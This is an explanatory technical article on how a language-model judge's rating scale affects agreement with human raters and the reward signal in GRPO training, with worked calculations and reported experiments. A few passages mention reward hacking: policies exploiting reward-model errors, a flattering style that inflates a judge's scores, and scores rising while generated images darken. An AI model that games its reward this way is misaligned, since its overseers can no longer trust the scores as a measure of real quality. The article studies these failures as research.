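# Rating Scale Range and Granularity in Language-Model Reward Judgments

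## How a judge's score becomes a reward

Researchers call a language model a judge when it grades another language model's work. The judge receives a question, an answer and instructions, and returns a verdict, such as pass or fail, a number from 1 to 10, or a number from 0 to 100. Judges first served as a cheap substitute for human graders in evaluations, and developers now also use their scores to train models. A single line of the judge's prompt often sets the grading scale. The choice of scale can affect how closely the scores match those of human raters and how much a model in training learns from them.

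The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the idea with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat observes the temperature and switches the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule it uses to choose on or off at each temperature. This rule is close to random at first, but after much trial and error it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

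For a language model, the policy is the model itself. The prompt takes the place of the room temperature, and the whole response counts as one action with one reward. In mathematics or programming, a short program can often check the answer and issue the reward. No such program exists for medical advice, so a judge supplies the reward instead. Much of the appeal of using a model as the judge is its low price. Lambert estimates that one item of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, while one item of feedback from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

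### From prompt to policy update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a simple version of this loop in *Rubrics as Rewards*, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the policy and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the judge. One of their medical prompts describes a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because overcorrection can cause complications.

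The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. In the simplest setup, the judge receives the prompt, one response, and an instruction to rate overall quality from 1 to 10, "where 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent". It outputs one whole number in a fixed format. The training code rescales that number to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

The update comes from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each response with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. Together they form a response group. For response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the group-relative advantage is

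$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to produce that response again, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push. GRPO also limits how far a single update can go and penalises drift from the starting model.

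Suppose for simplicity that the group has four responses, which the judge scores 8, 8, 7 and 5. The response scored 5 recommends the full 780, an overdose. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the advantages are 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. The policy moves toward the two responses scored 8 and away from the one scored 5. The response scored 7 doesn't move the policy in either direction because its score equals the mean. If the other three responses had each scored 4, the same 7 would have earned an advantage of 1.73.

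The formula also gives the same advantages if every reward in a group is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. If a judge on a 0–100 scale gave exactly ten times the score it would have given on 0–10, the switch would have no effect on training. With this formula, the range matters only if it changes how the judge grades. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because dividing by a small number inflates the updates from prompts where nearly all responses score alike. In that variant, a 0–100 reward yields advantages twenty times as large as the same reward on 0–5, unless the code rescales it first.

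Either version keeps only the score differences between responses in a group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when a reward function gives most of a group the same score, the advantages shrink toward zero, regardless of how many of those responses were wrong.

### Four choices inside "the scale"

A "1–10 scale" combines at least four settings: its range, its granularity, which points are labelled, and how the training code gets a number from the judge.

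A scale's range is its lowest and highest scores, and its granularity is the number of distinct scores it allows. A wider range usually has more steps, as 0–100 does compared with 0–5 in whole numbers, but it doesn't have to. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They allowed fractions on all three scales so that they could vary the range without also fixing the number of steps.

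The 0–5 scale differs from the 1–5 scale of ordinary questionnaires, with which it is easily confused. It includes a zero, spans five units instead of four, and allows fractional scores such as 3.5 or 4.25. A 1–5 scale in whole numbers has only five scores, so a rater cannot place a response between 3 and 4. A result for 0–5 with fractions therefore does not carry over to 1–5 in whole numbers. Even when fractions are allowed, a judge might still give mostly 3s and 4s. Its effective granularity, meaning the number of scores it gives with any frequency, would then be far below what the scale allows.

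A labelled point is a score that the prompt describes in words. The plain prompt of Gunjal and colleagues labels only the two ends of the scale. *PersonalPlan* (2026), a system for planning programming lessons, uses judges for evaluation. Their prompts describe concrete behaviour at 1, 3 and 5 and leave 2 and 4 to be interpolated. *Taming Variability* (2025), on controlling the risk of bad model outputs, uses a 0–100 scale with one decimal place, which gives 1,001 possible scores. Its prompt includes three worked examples (low, middle and high) to keep the scores from bunching together.

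A judge's other instructions can matter a great deal even when the rating scale stays the same. Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with a judge that gave the same 1–10 rating but had a checklist of criteria for each prompt. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best checklist method beat the plain 1–10 judge by up to 31% in relative terms. A fair comparison of scales therefore has to keep the other instructions the same.

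Checklists raise another complication, which is where to count the granularity. In many pipelines the judge gives a pass/fail verdict on each criterion, and the code combines the verdicts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. One generic checklist in *Rubrics as Rewards* has four criteria of equal weight, so the reward can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The prompt-specific checklists average 7.5 criteria with unequal weights, which allows many more values. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pass/fail verdict on each criterion with a 0–10 rating, which refined a reward that already had more than two values.

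Usually the judge prints a score and the code reads that number directly. If the judge samples its output at random, the same response might get a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Li and colleagues set it to 1 and *Taming Variability* sets it to 0.2, while Lambert mentions 0 as a common way to make ratings more consistent.

The code can also compute the reward from the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores, instead of from the score it prints. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected score, $E = \sum_k k\,p(k)$, where $p(k)$ is the judge's probability for score $k$. Suppose two responses both receive a printed 4, but the judge put 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 for one, and 90% on 4 and 10% on 3 for the other. The expected scores are 4.4 and 3.9, which breaks the tie without changing the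 prompt. But the method needs each score to fit in one token, the unit of text a model emits in a single step, so Liu and colleagues used 1–5 for these judges and kept 1–10 for judges whose probabilities they could not read. A comparison between the two kinds of judge therefore mixes the effects of range, granularity and reading method.

### What agreement with human raters can mean

Much of the research on scales compares a judge's scores with human scores, and the various statistics demand different things of the judge.

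Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. Spearman's coefficient replaces each score with its rank and then correlates the ranks. Kendall's coefficient is the number of response pairs that the judge and the human put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1 to 1. Ties, which are common on coarse scales, complicate both coefficients, and versions of Kendall's differ in how they handle them.

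The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, can demand the same numbers. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as a ratio: the variance of interest, which here means real differences between the responses, divided by that variance plus all the unwanted variance. The version written ICC(A,1) measures absolute agreement for a single rater, and it treats a rater's constant generosity as unwanted variance. ICC(C,1) measures consistency and ignores constant generosity. If consistency comes out higher than absolute agreement, the raters differ by a systematic bias. With two raters, such as one human and one judge, and $n$ items, the formula that Li and colleagues use comes to

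$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{M_{\text{items}} - M_{\text{error}}}{M_{\text{items}} + M_{\text{error}} + \frac{2}{n}\left(M_{\text{raters}} - M_{\text{error}}\right)}$$

Each $M$ is a mean square, a measure of variation: between the items, between the raters, and in the error left over.

Say a human gives five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives the same responses 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. The order agrees perfectly, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1. The ordinary Pearson correlation is 1 as well, because the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the human's. Li and colleagues prefer the ICC for this reason: Pearson's coefficient ignores shifts in calibration. The mean squares are 2.8125 for items, 2.5 for raters and 0.3125 for error, which gives

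$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{2.8125 - 0.3125}{2.8125 + 0.3125 + \frac{2}{5}(2.5 - 0.3125)} = \frac{2.5}{4} = 0.625$$

ICC(C,1) for the same scores is 0.8. It falls short of 1 because the judge's scores rise in half-point steps where the human's rise in whole points. The further drop to 0.625 occurs because the judge scores one point higher than the human on average.

Pass/fail verdicts need other tools. Suppose a human and a judge each pass 90 responses out of 100, and they agree on 90 of the 100: 85 passes and 5 fails. That sounds strong, but two raters who each passed 90% at random would already agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* defines it as

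$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

with $P_o$ the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. What counts as chance is itself a choice. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* also lists a definition in which each rater tosses a fair coin, so that chance agreement is 50%, and under that definition the same verdicts score 0.8.

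Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction using disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. On a numerical scale, it can also treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5, which plain kappa cannot do.

F1 is calculated for one class at a time, with the human verdicts taken as correct. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's fails that are real fails) and recall (the share of real fails that the judge catches). In the example, both are 5 out of 10 for fails, so F1 for fails is 0.5. For passes, the same verdicts give an F1 of 0.94.

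### The right order and the right number

Which of these statistics matters depends on what the scores are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives an example from psychology. Raters who differ in overall generosity can still help a researcher find the most attractive faces in a set, but they are much less useful for finding every face above a fixed score.

Training with group-relative advantages is close to the task of finding the best in a set. *PearlVLA* (2026), which trains robot-control models this way, describes the role of the advantage as "local ranking". Suppose the five responses from the ICC example form one response group. The human's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and the judge's have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Both sets yield the same advantages: −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. The judge's scores would therefore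 train the policy exactly as the human's would, even though their absolute agreement is only 0.625. In an evaluation report, however, the judge's average would be 4 out of 5, compared with the human's 3.

The spacing between scores also affects the advantages, so getting the order right isn't quite enough. A judge that gave those responses 1, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9 and 5 would still have perfect rank correlation with the human, but the advantages would be −2.00, 0.40, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.60. Training would now encourage the response that the human rated 2, with an advantage only 0.20 below that of the best response.

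High absolute agreement also doesn't guarantee a useful reward. For example, a human might score two responses to a hard prompt 1 and 2, and two responses to an easy prompt 4 and 5, while a judge gives 1.5 to both responses on the hard prompt and 4.5 to both on the easy one. Across the four responses ICC(A,1) is 0.96, which most researchers would call excellent. But the judge agrees with the human only about the difference between the prompts, and GRPO removes that difference when it subtracts each prompt's mean score. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the policy learns nothing from either prompt.

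These are toy cases, but Zhang and colleagues found in real training runs that better judgments do not always produce better policies. The best scale for a reward may therefore differ from the best scale for an evaluation report. A reward must put responses to the same prompt in the right order, with reasonable spacing, while a report may need the scores themselves to be accurate, especially if it sets a pass mark or compares a judge's average with a human one.

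## What the mathematics says about coarse and fine rewards

Changing the units of a judge's scores does not affect group-relative advantages, but a new grading scale can also change which responses tie. Equal scores give the policy no information about which response is better.

### Why the range cancels

Let a new scale turn each score $r_i$ into $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive. Going from 0–5 to 0–100 means $a = 20$ and $b = 0$. Going from 1–5 to 0–1 means $a = 1/4$ and $b = -1/4$. The group's mean $m$ becomes $am + b$. Its standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, because adding a constant doesn't change the spread. The new advantage is

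$$A_i' = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a m + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - m}{s} = A_i$$

*ViRA* (2026), a paper on training agents that inspect very large images, proves the same result even when $a$ and $b$ differ from one response group to the next. It also proves that the squared advantages average 1 in any group whose scores are not all equal. Scores of 10, 50 and 90 therefore give the same advantages as scores of 49, 50 and 51.

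The proof applies only when scores on one scale are a linear function of scores on the other. A judge that gives three responses 3, 4 and 5 out of 5 might give them 70, 85 and 90 out of 100. The advantages would then change from −1.22, 0 and 1.22 to −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98.

### When the range still matters

Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, a wider range does enlarge the advantages, but the policy does not necessarily learn faster. Adam, a common optimiser, sets its step size relative to recent gradients, which cancels out an overall change of scale, as Li, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026). A wider range still changes the balance between the reward and the other terms in the objective.

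Usually the main other term is a penalty on drift from the starting model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where KL measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If every reward grows twentyfold and $\lambda$ stays fixed, the result is the same as cutting $\lambda$ to a twentieth. GRPO escapes this problem because it divides the range out before the penalty comes in.

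Dividing by the standard deviation does not cancel the effect of the scale's range when developers add the judge's score to other rewards. If they subtract one point from any response that runs too long, the penalty is a fifth of the range on a 0–5 scale but a hundredth on a 0–100 scale. GRPO divides the total reward, so the judge's score and the penalty keep the same proportions.

The extra reward gets far too much weight when the main reward is the same for the whole group, because it is then the only term that varies and division scales it up to full size. *ViRA* works out a case with twelve correct answers, one of which receives a small penalty for an extra zoom. That answer's advantage is −3.32 however small the penalty is, while a wrong answer in a half-correct group gets only −1. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the general result that the weight on the added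 reward cancels out completely when the main reward is uniform, but generally not in mixed groups. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this problem in agent training, where changing the weight of a small prediction reward tenfold produced no trend in the advantages, which reached 7 to 9 in size, and training collapsed at every weight.

One remedy is to treat the parts separately. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) divides only the correctness reward by its standard deviation and leaves the penalty for each tool call in its original units. The problem also matters when choosing a judge scale, because a coarse scale produces more groups in which every response gets the same score, and in those groups only side rewards distinguish the responses.

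### Four responses on four scales

Suppose four responses to one prompt have true qualities of 0.62, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.91, where 0 is worst and 1 is best. A judge perceives these qualities exactly and rounds each to the nearest grade. Before rounding, a quality of $q$ becomes $1 + 4q$ on a 1–5 scale, $1 + 9q$ on a 1–10 scale, and $100q$ on a 0–100 scale.

| Scale | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
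| Pass/fail, pass mark 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | no signal |
| 1–5 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 1–10 | 7, 7, 8, 9 | −0.90, −0.90, 0.30, 1.51 |
| 0–100 | 62, 68, 74, 91 | −1.09, −0.53, 0.02, 1.59 |

With pass/fail, the policy learns nothing from this prompt, although one response is far better than the rest. This is partly due to the choice of pass mark. With a mark of 0.7, two responses would fail and two would pass, giving advantages of −1 for each fail and 1 for each pass. With a mark of 0.8, only the best response would pass, giving it an advantage of 1.73 and the other three −0.58 each.

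The 1–10 scale ties the two weakest responses, which the 1–5 scale separates, because it lacks the 1–5 cut point that falls between them. On 1–5, the cut point between grades 3 and 4 is at a quality of 0.625. The nearest cut points on 1–10 are at 0.611 and 0.722, and both responses lie between those values. A finer scale is guaranteed to keep every distinction a coarser scale makes only if it includes all the coarser scale's cut points. A whole-number scale from 0 to 100 includes those of 1–5 but not those of 1–10.

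Even so, the 1–10 scale matches the 0–100 advantages better overall here, with a total squared error of 0.26, compared with 0.42 for the 1–5 scale. More grades usually help, but they can make the result worse for a particular pair.

### How often pass/fail gives no signal

Suppose each response to a prompt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ responses pass with probability $p^G$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both can't happen at once, so the chance of a uniform group, in which every response gets the same reward, is

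$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, the chance that all of them get the same reward is 0.8% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.9$, and 92% at $p = 0.99$. A pass/fail reward therefore distinguishes between responses less often as the policy improves, even if the passing responses still differ a lot in quality. Larger groups help but require more sampling. At $p = 0.9$, sixteen responses reduce the chance from 43% to 19%.

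Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B on each. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. The figure was 43% when they drew groups from the model's recorded attempts instead of using the formula. At a group size of 64, 17% would still give no signal, including the 11% that the model had solved either every time or never, for which the formula predicts no signal at any group size. An automatic checker had marked these answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge's verdicts.

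The formula extends to more grades. If a response gets grade $k$ with probability $p_k$, the chance of a uniform group is $\sum_k p_k^G$. For the prompt with a 90% pass rate, the chance falls from 43% to 0.3% if the judge splits the passes evenly into "adequate" and "good". If the judge calls 80% of responses adequate and only 10% good, it falls to 17%. The extra grade helps much less when the judge seldom uses it, so effective granularity matters more than the number of grades on the scale.

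Uniform groups can also be avoided without a finer scale. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained models to recommend films in answer to Reddit requests. When they gave a reward of 1 for matching a title from one randomly chosen reply, and 0 otherwise, 55% of the comparisons carried no signal before training began. Counting a match with any of the replies cut that to 12%, with the reward still 0 or 1. Another method, DAPO, discards uniform groups and samples replacements. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, it learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

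When a group contains both passing and failing responses, the the strength of the update depends on how evenly they split. Bay and Yearick show that if $k$ of the $G$ responses pass, the GRPO update equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the contrast between the passing and failing responses. For a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 when four pass and 0.33 when one does. Dropping the division by the standard deviation squares the multiplier, to 0.25 and 0.11, which further weakens updates from lopsided groups relative to even ones. Either way, a pass mark near the middle of the policy's current range gives the strongest updates, and that middle moves as the policy learns.

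### What grouping costs when quality is normal

Statisticians studied the loss from coarse grades long before language models. Cox (1957) asked how to sort observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for normally distributed data. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, describes a general version that replaces each value with the mean of its group and chooses the cut points that minimize the variance within groups. The best cut points lie halfway between the means of neighbouring groups.

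For two groups and a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cut point is 0. The group means are −0.798 and 0.798, so the grouped variable has a variance of $0.798^2$, or 0.64. The original variance was 1, so two grades keep 64% of it. Three grades with cut points at ±0.61 keep 81%, and five grades with cut points at ±0.38 and ±1.24 keep 92%.

When there are many groups, the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of their number. For a normal variable, Eubank's formula gives a loss of roughly $2.7/n^2$ for $n$ groups, so ten well-placed grades lose less than 3%, and going from ten grades to a hundred can recover no more than that. By this measure, most of the benefit of a fine scale comes from the first few grades.

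These figures are a best case because they assume that quality is normally distributed, the judge makes no errors, and the cut points suit the distribution. A pass mark that 90% of responses clear, for example, keeps only 34% of the variance. For GRPO, the relevant distribution is that of the responses to a single prompt. Five grades that separate responses well across a whole dataset may still put every response to an easy prompt in the top grade.

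In *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*, Agresti (1976) cut pairs of correlated normal variables into categories in 226 different ways and calculated how much larger a sample a researcher would need to detect the association. The loss of efficiency closely followed the share of tied pairs. With a correlation of 0.5 between the variables, Kendall's coefficient without a correction for ties is 0.33. Splitting both variables at the median lowers it to 0.17, and splitting both at the tenth percentile lowers it to 0.05.

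Ties matter to GRPO for a similar reason. A response's reward minus the group mean is the same as its average difference from every response in the group, itself included:

$$r_i - m = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_i - r_j)$$

A tied pair adds zero to that sum. The policy can still learn that both responses beat a third, but not which of the two to prefer.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues studied reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score responses. Their mathematics applies to any bounded reward, so it also covers a judge's scores. They define accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward ranks correctly, and reward variance as the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn at random from the policy, so it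 is low when the responses the policy is likely to write get similar rewards.

The first theorem shows that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3, however accurate the reward is. If the gaps between scores shrink to a tenth, the variance falls to a hundredth and the minimum time grows 4.6-fold. A further theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a reward that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate reward works because it scores one good response much higher than everything else.

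In their experiments, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, as the policy and a strong reward model as a stand-in for the true human preference. They trained five reward models that put 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs in the right order, and made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. The sixth was 100% accurate, but its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The policy trained on it improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate rewards. Across the rewards they tested, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy.

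Accuracy still matters over longer runs. In the same experiments, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate reward models and could start to fall, as the policy learned to exploit their errors. The negative correlation is also partly due to the set of rewards, which includes one designed to be accurate and slow.

Two details affect how far this result applies to grading scales. Razin and colleagues put all their rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, and a wider range alone would then look like a better teacher. Their main experiments also used RLOO, a training method that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Under GRPO, that division would undo a uniform compression of one group's scores, but it can't restore differences lost to rounding. If a judge places every response between 86 and 90 on a 0–100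 scale, GRPO can magnify the differences that remain. On the 1–10 scale of the earlier example, all those responses would get a 9.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, and Razin and colleagues prove that different starting policies can need different reward models. The same should hold for grading scales. A scale that separates a weak policy's responses may give nearly all of a stronger policy's responses the top grade.

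### What a third grade adds

Pass/fail verdicts can also stay the same while quality changes. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a fixed cutoff. If the cutoff is 60, responses that score 40, 55, 65 and 90 get fail, fail, pass and pass. Moving every score halfway toward the cutoff, to 50, 57.5, 62.5 and 75, leaves these verdicts unchanged, even though the best response loses 15 points. Cole calls such a change a stretch, whether the scores move toward the cutoff or away from it. Adding a third grade with a second cutoff at 45 would reveal this stretch, because the weakest response would move from the bottom grade to the middle one.

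Cole's main theorem makes this exact for normally distributed scores. Let the scores on one criterion have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the cutoff be $\tau$. The pass rate determines only the ratio $(\mu - \tau)/\sigma$. For example, a pass rate of 70% fits both a mean about 5 points above the cutoff with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean about 10 points above with a standard deviation of 20. A second cutoff $\tau'$ determines another ratio, $(\mu - \tau')/\sigma$. Subtracting the second ratio from the first gives $(\tau' - \tau)/\sigma$. Since the distance between the cutoffs is known, this determines $\sigma$, and then $\mu$.

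The theorem extends this to a judge that grades several criteria at once. Even the full table of which criteria pass together leaves one possible stretch for each pass/fail criterion. Using three grades for a criterion removes its stretch, so a fourth or fifth grade removes nothing more. A pass/fail criterion keeps its stretch even if every other criterion in the checklist has three or more grades. If the scores aren't normally distributed, extra cutoffs still constrain their distribution at more points, but a scale with finitely many grades can't detect some changes within a grade.

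Even a continuous score can fail to distinguish real improvement from a flattering style that impresses the judge on every criterion. Cole assumes that a single underlying factor, something like general competence, raises the scores on all criteria, some more than others. Real improvement then raises each criterion's score in proportion to its sensitivity to that factor. If a flattering style raises the scores in the same proportions, telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as correct answers kept out of training or a separate judge.

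Cole tested these ideas on policies trained with Qwen3-4B on MATH (competition mathematics), SciBench (college-level science) and HealthBench. A larger Qwen model graded each response as 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria each for MATH and SciBench and four for HealthBench. Cole fitted the normal model to 8,192 early responses from each of MATH and SciBench, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. The pass/fail verdicts did not change for any of the 14 criteria, but with three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 responses detected the stretch at least 96.5% of the time.

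That is close to a check of the theorem itself, because the stretches were artificial and both distributions were known in advance. Stretching the judge's actual scores gave the same pattern, so the effect doesn't depend on the fitted model alone. Cole also constructed a real gain and a fake one on MATH that had identical three-grade results but differed by 18 percentage points in predicted accuracy.

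On MATH and SciBench, the one-factor model predicted how the share of each grade would shift during training much better than an assumption of no change, with errors of 0.12 against 0.32 and 0.08 against 0.31. On HealthBench it did worse, at 0.14 against 0.11. Cole suggests that medical responses may improve on one criterion at a time instead of on all of them together.

Cole searched ordinary training outputs and found no case of a policy reaching an exactly invisible change by itself. The experiments also don't compare policies trained on two grades with policies trained on three, so they support a third grade as a way to notice more of what a policy is doing, but don't show that it produces a better policy. Cole also gives reasons not to add many more grades. Every cutoff between grades has to stay fixed, and the estimated cutoffs already drifted during training by more than chance would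 explain. On one criterion, the judge used the middle grade for only 7% of responses.

### When one point steers the update

Now suppose the judge makes an error and gives four equally good responses scores of 90, 90, 90 and 91 on a 0–100 scale. The mean is 90.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are −0.58 for the first three responses and 1.73 for the fourth. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 100 would give the same advantages, so one point of noise affects the update as strongly as a hundred-point difference. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two responses, any difference in scores gives advantages of −1 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which response scored higher.

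Li, Jiang and colleagues put a limit on this effect. With 0/1 rewards and eight responses, the standard deviation of a group that isn't uniform lies between 0.35 and 0.53, so division can't magnify one group much more than another. But if a finer reward has steps of size $\delta$ on a range from 0 to 1, division can magnify a single step by up to $1/\delta$, which is a hundredfold for whole-number scores from 0 to 100 rescaled to that range.

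They encountered this problem in practice when they replaced their 0/1 reward with the fraction of Reddit users who had named a film. A film named by one user out of forty could then receive the same advantage as a film named by all forty. A run with Llama-3.2-3B collapsed after about 850 steps. But when they added a control on list length, Qwen3.5-2B trained as well on the fractions as on the 0/1 reward. They conclude that hundredfold magnification is a worst case, not a typical outcome.

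Noise does more harm when the responses in a group are close in true quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. The variance in a group is then roughly $\operatorname{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, it accounts for about 4% of the variance when true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and 80% when true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives both groups' rewards the same spread, so the group that is mostly noise influences the policy update as much as the other.

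The same work tested leaving out the division by the standard deviation as a remedy. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with fine-grained reward model scores, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference on mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards. Combining fine-grained scores with this division is therefore riskier than using either alone.

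Random errors tend to average out over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this in image generation, where reward models gave near-identical scores to similar images. Division magnified the small gaps between scores, including any caused by a reward model's biases. Under one reward model, scores kept rising during training while the images turned unnaturally dark. The paper's method instead compares images in pairs and uses each image's share of wins as its reward, which spreads the rewards out.

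Rounding to a coarser scale can also filter out noise. On the 1–10 scale of the earlier example, neighbouring cut points are 11 points apart in 0–100 terms. Two responses that differ by one point get different grades only about 9% of the time, so rounding removes most one-point errors, along with most real one-point differences. A real difference of 20 points always changes the grade on 1–10, and does so about 80% of the time on 1–5, where the cut points are 25 points apart. A coarse scale therefore helps when its steps are wider than the judge's errors but narrower than the real differences between responses. Even then, an error that crosses a cut point becomes a whole grade. For a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a one-point error that crosses a cut point counts as 11 points on 1–10 and 25 on 1–5.

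## Agreement with human ratings on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales

A coarse scale can filter out a judge's errors or hide real differences, depending on how large those errors are. Researchers usually measure the errors by comparing the judge's ratings with human ratings. Li and colleagues did this on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales and found the closest agreement on 0–5. However, agreement was only slightly closer than on 0–100, and an older experiment with GPT-4 favoured 1–10.

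### Twelve students and six judges

The 150 items came from six public benchmarks, 25 from each. STS-B items are rated for how similar two sentences are in meaning, ToxiGen items for how toxic a text is, and MoralChoice items for how sound a decision in a moral dilemma is. SummEval contains summaries of news articles, TruthfulQA contains answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and MT-Bench contains two-turn chatbot conversations.

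Twelve graduate students, six women and six men, scored every item on all three scales. They used one scale at a time, in random order, and waited about a week or more between sessions to make them less likely to recall their earlier scores. The six language-model judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B, and all answered without extended reasoning.

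For the main comparison, Li and colleagues separately averaged the twelve human scores and the six judges' scores for each item, then computed ICC(A,1), which measures absolute agreement, between the two sets of averages.

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
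| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Agreement between human and judge scores is highest on the 0–5 scale overall and on four of the six benchmarks. It is highest on 0–100 for STS-B and on 0–10 for MT-Bench. The 0–10 scale has the lowest agreement on the other five benchmarks. The average gap between human and judge scores is also smallest on 0–5, at 11.1% of the range, compared with 11.5% on 0–100 and 12.2% on 0–10.

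The best scale also varies by judge. Agreement with the students was highest on 0–5 for GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and on 0–100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-7B. Llama-3.3-70B agreed equally well on both. Agreement depended far more on the judge than on the scale. On 0–5, the ICC ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o, while the pooled ICCs for the three scales differed by at most 0.05.

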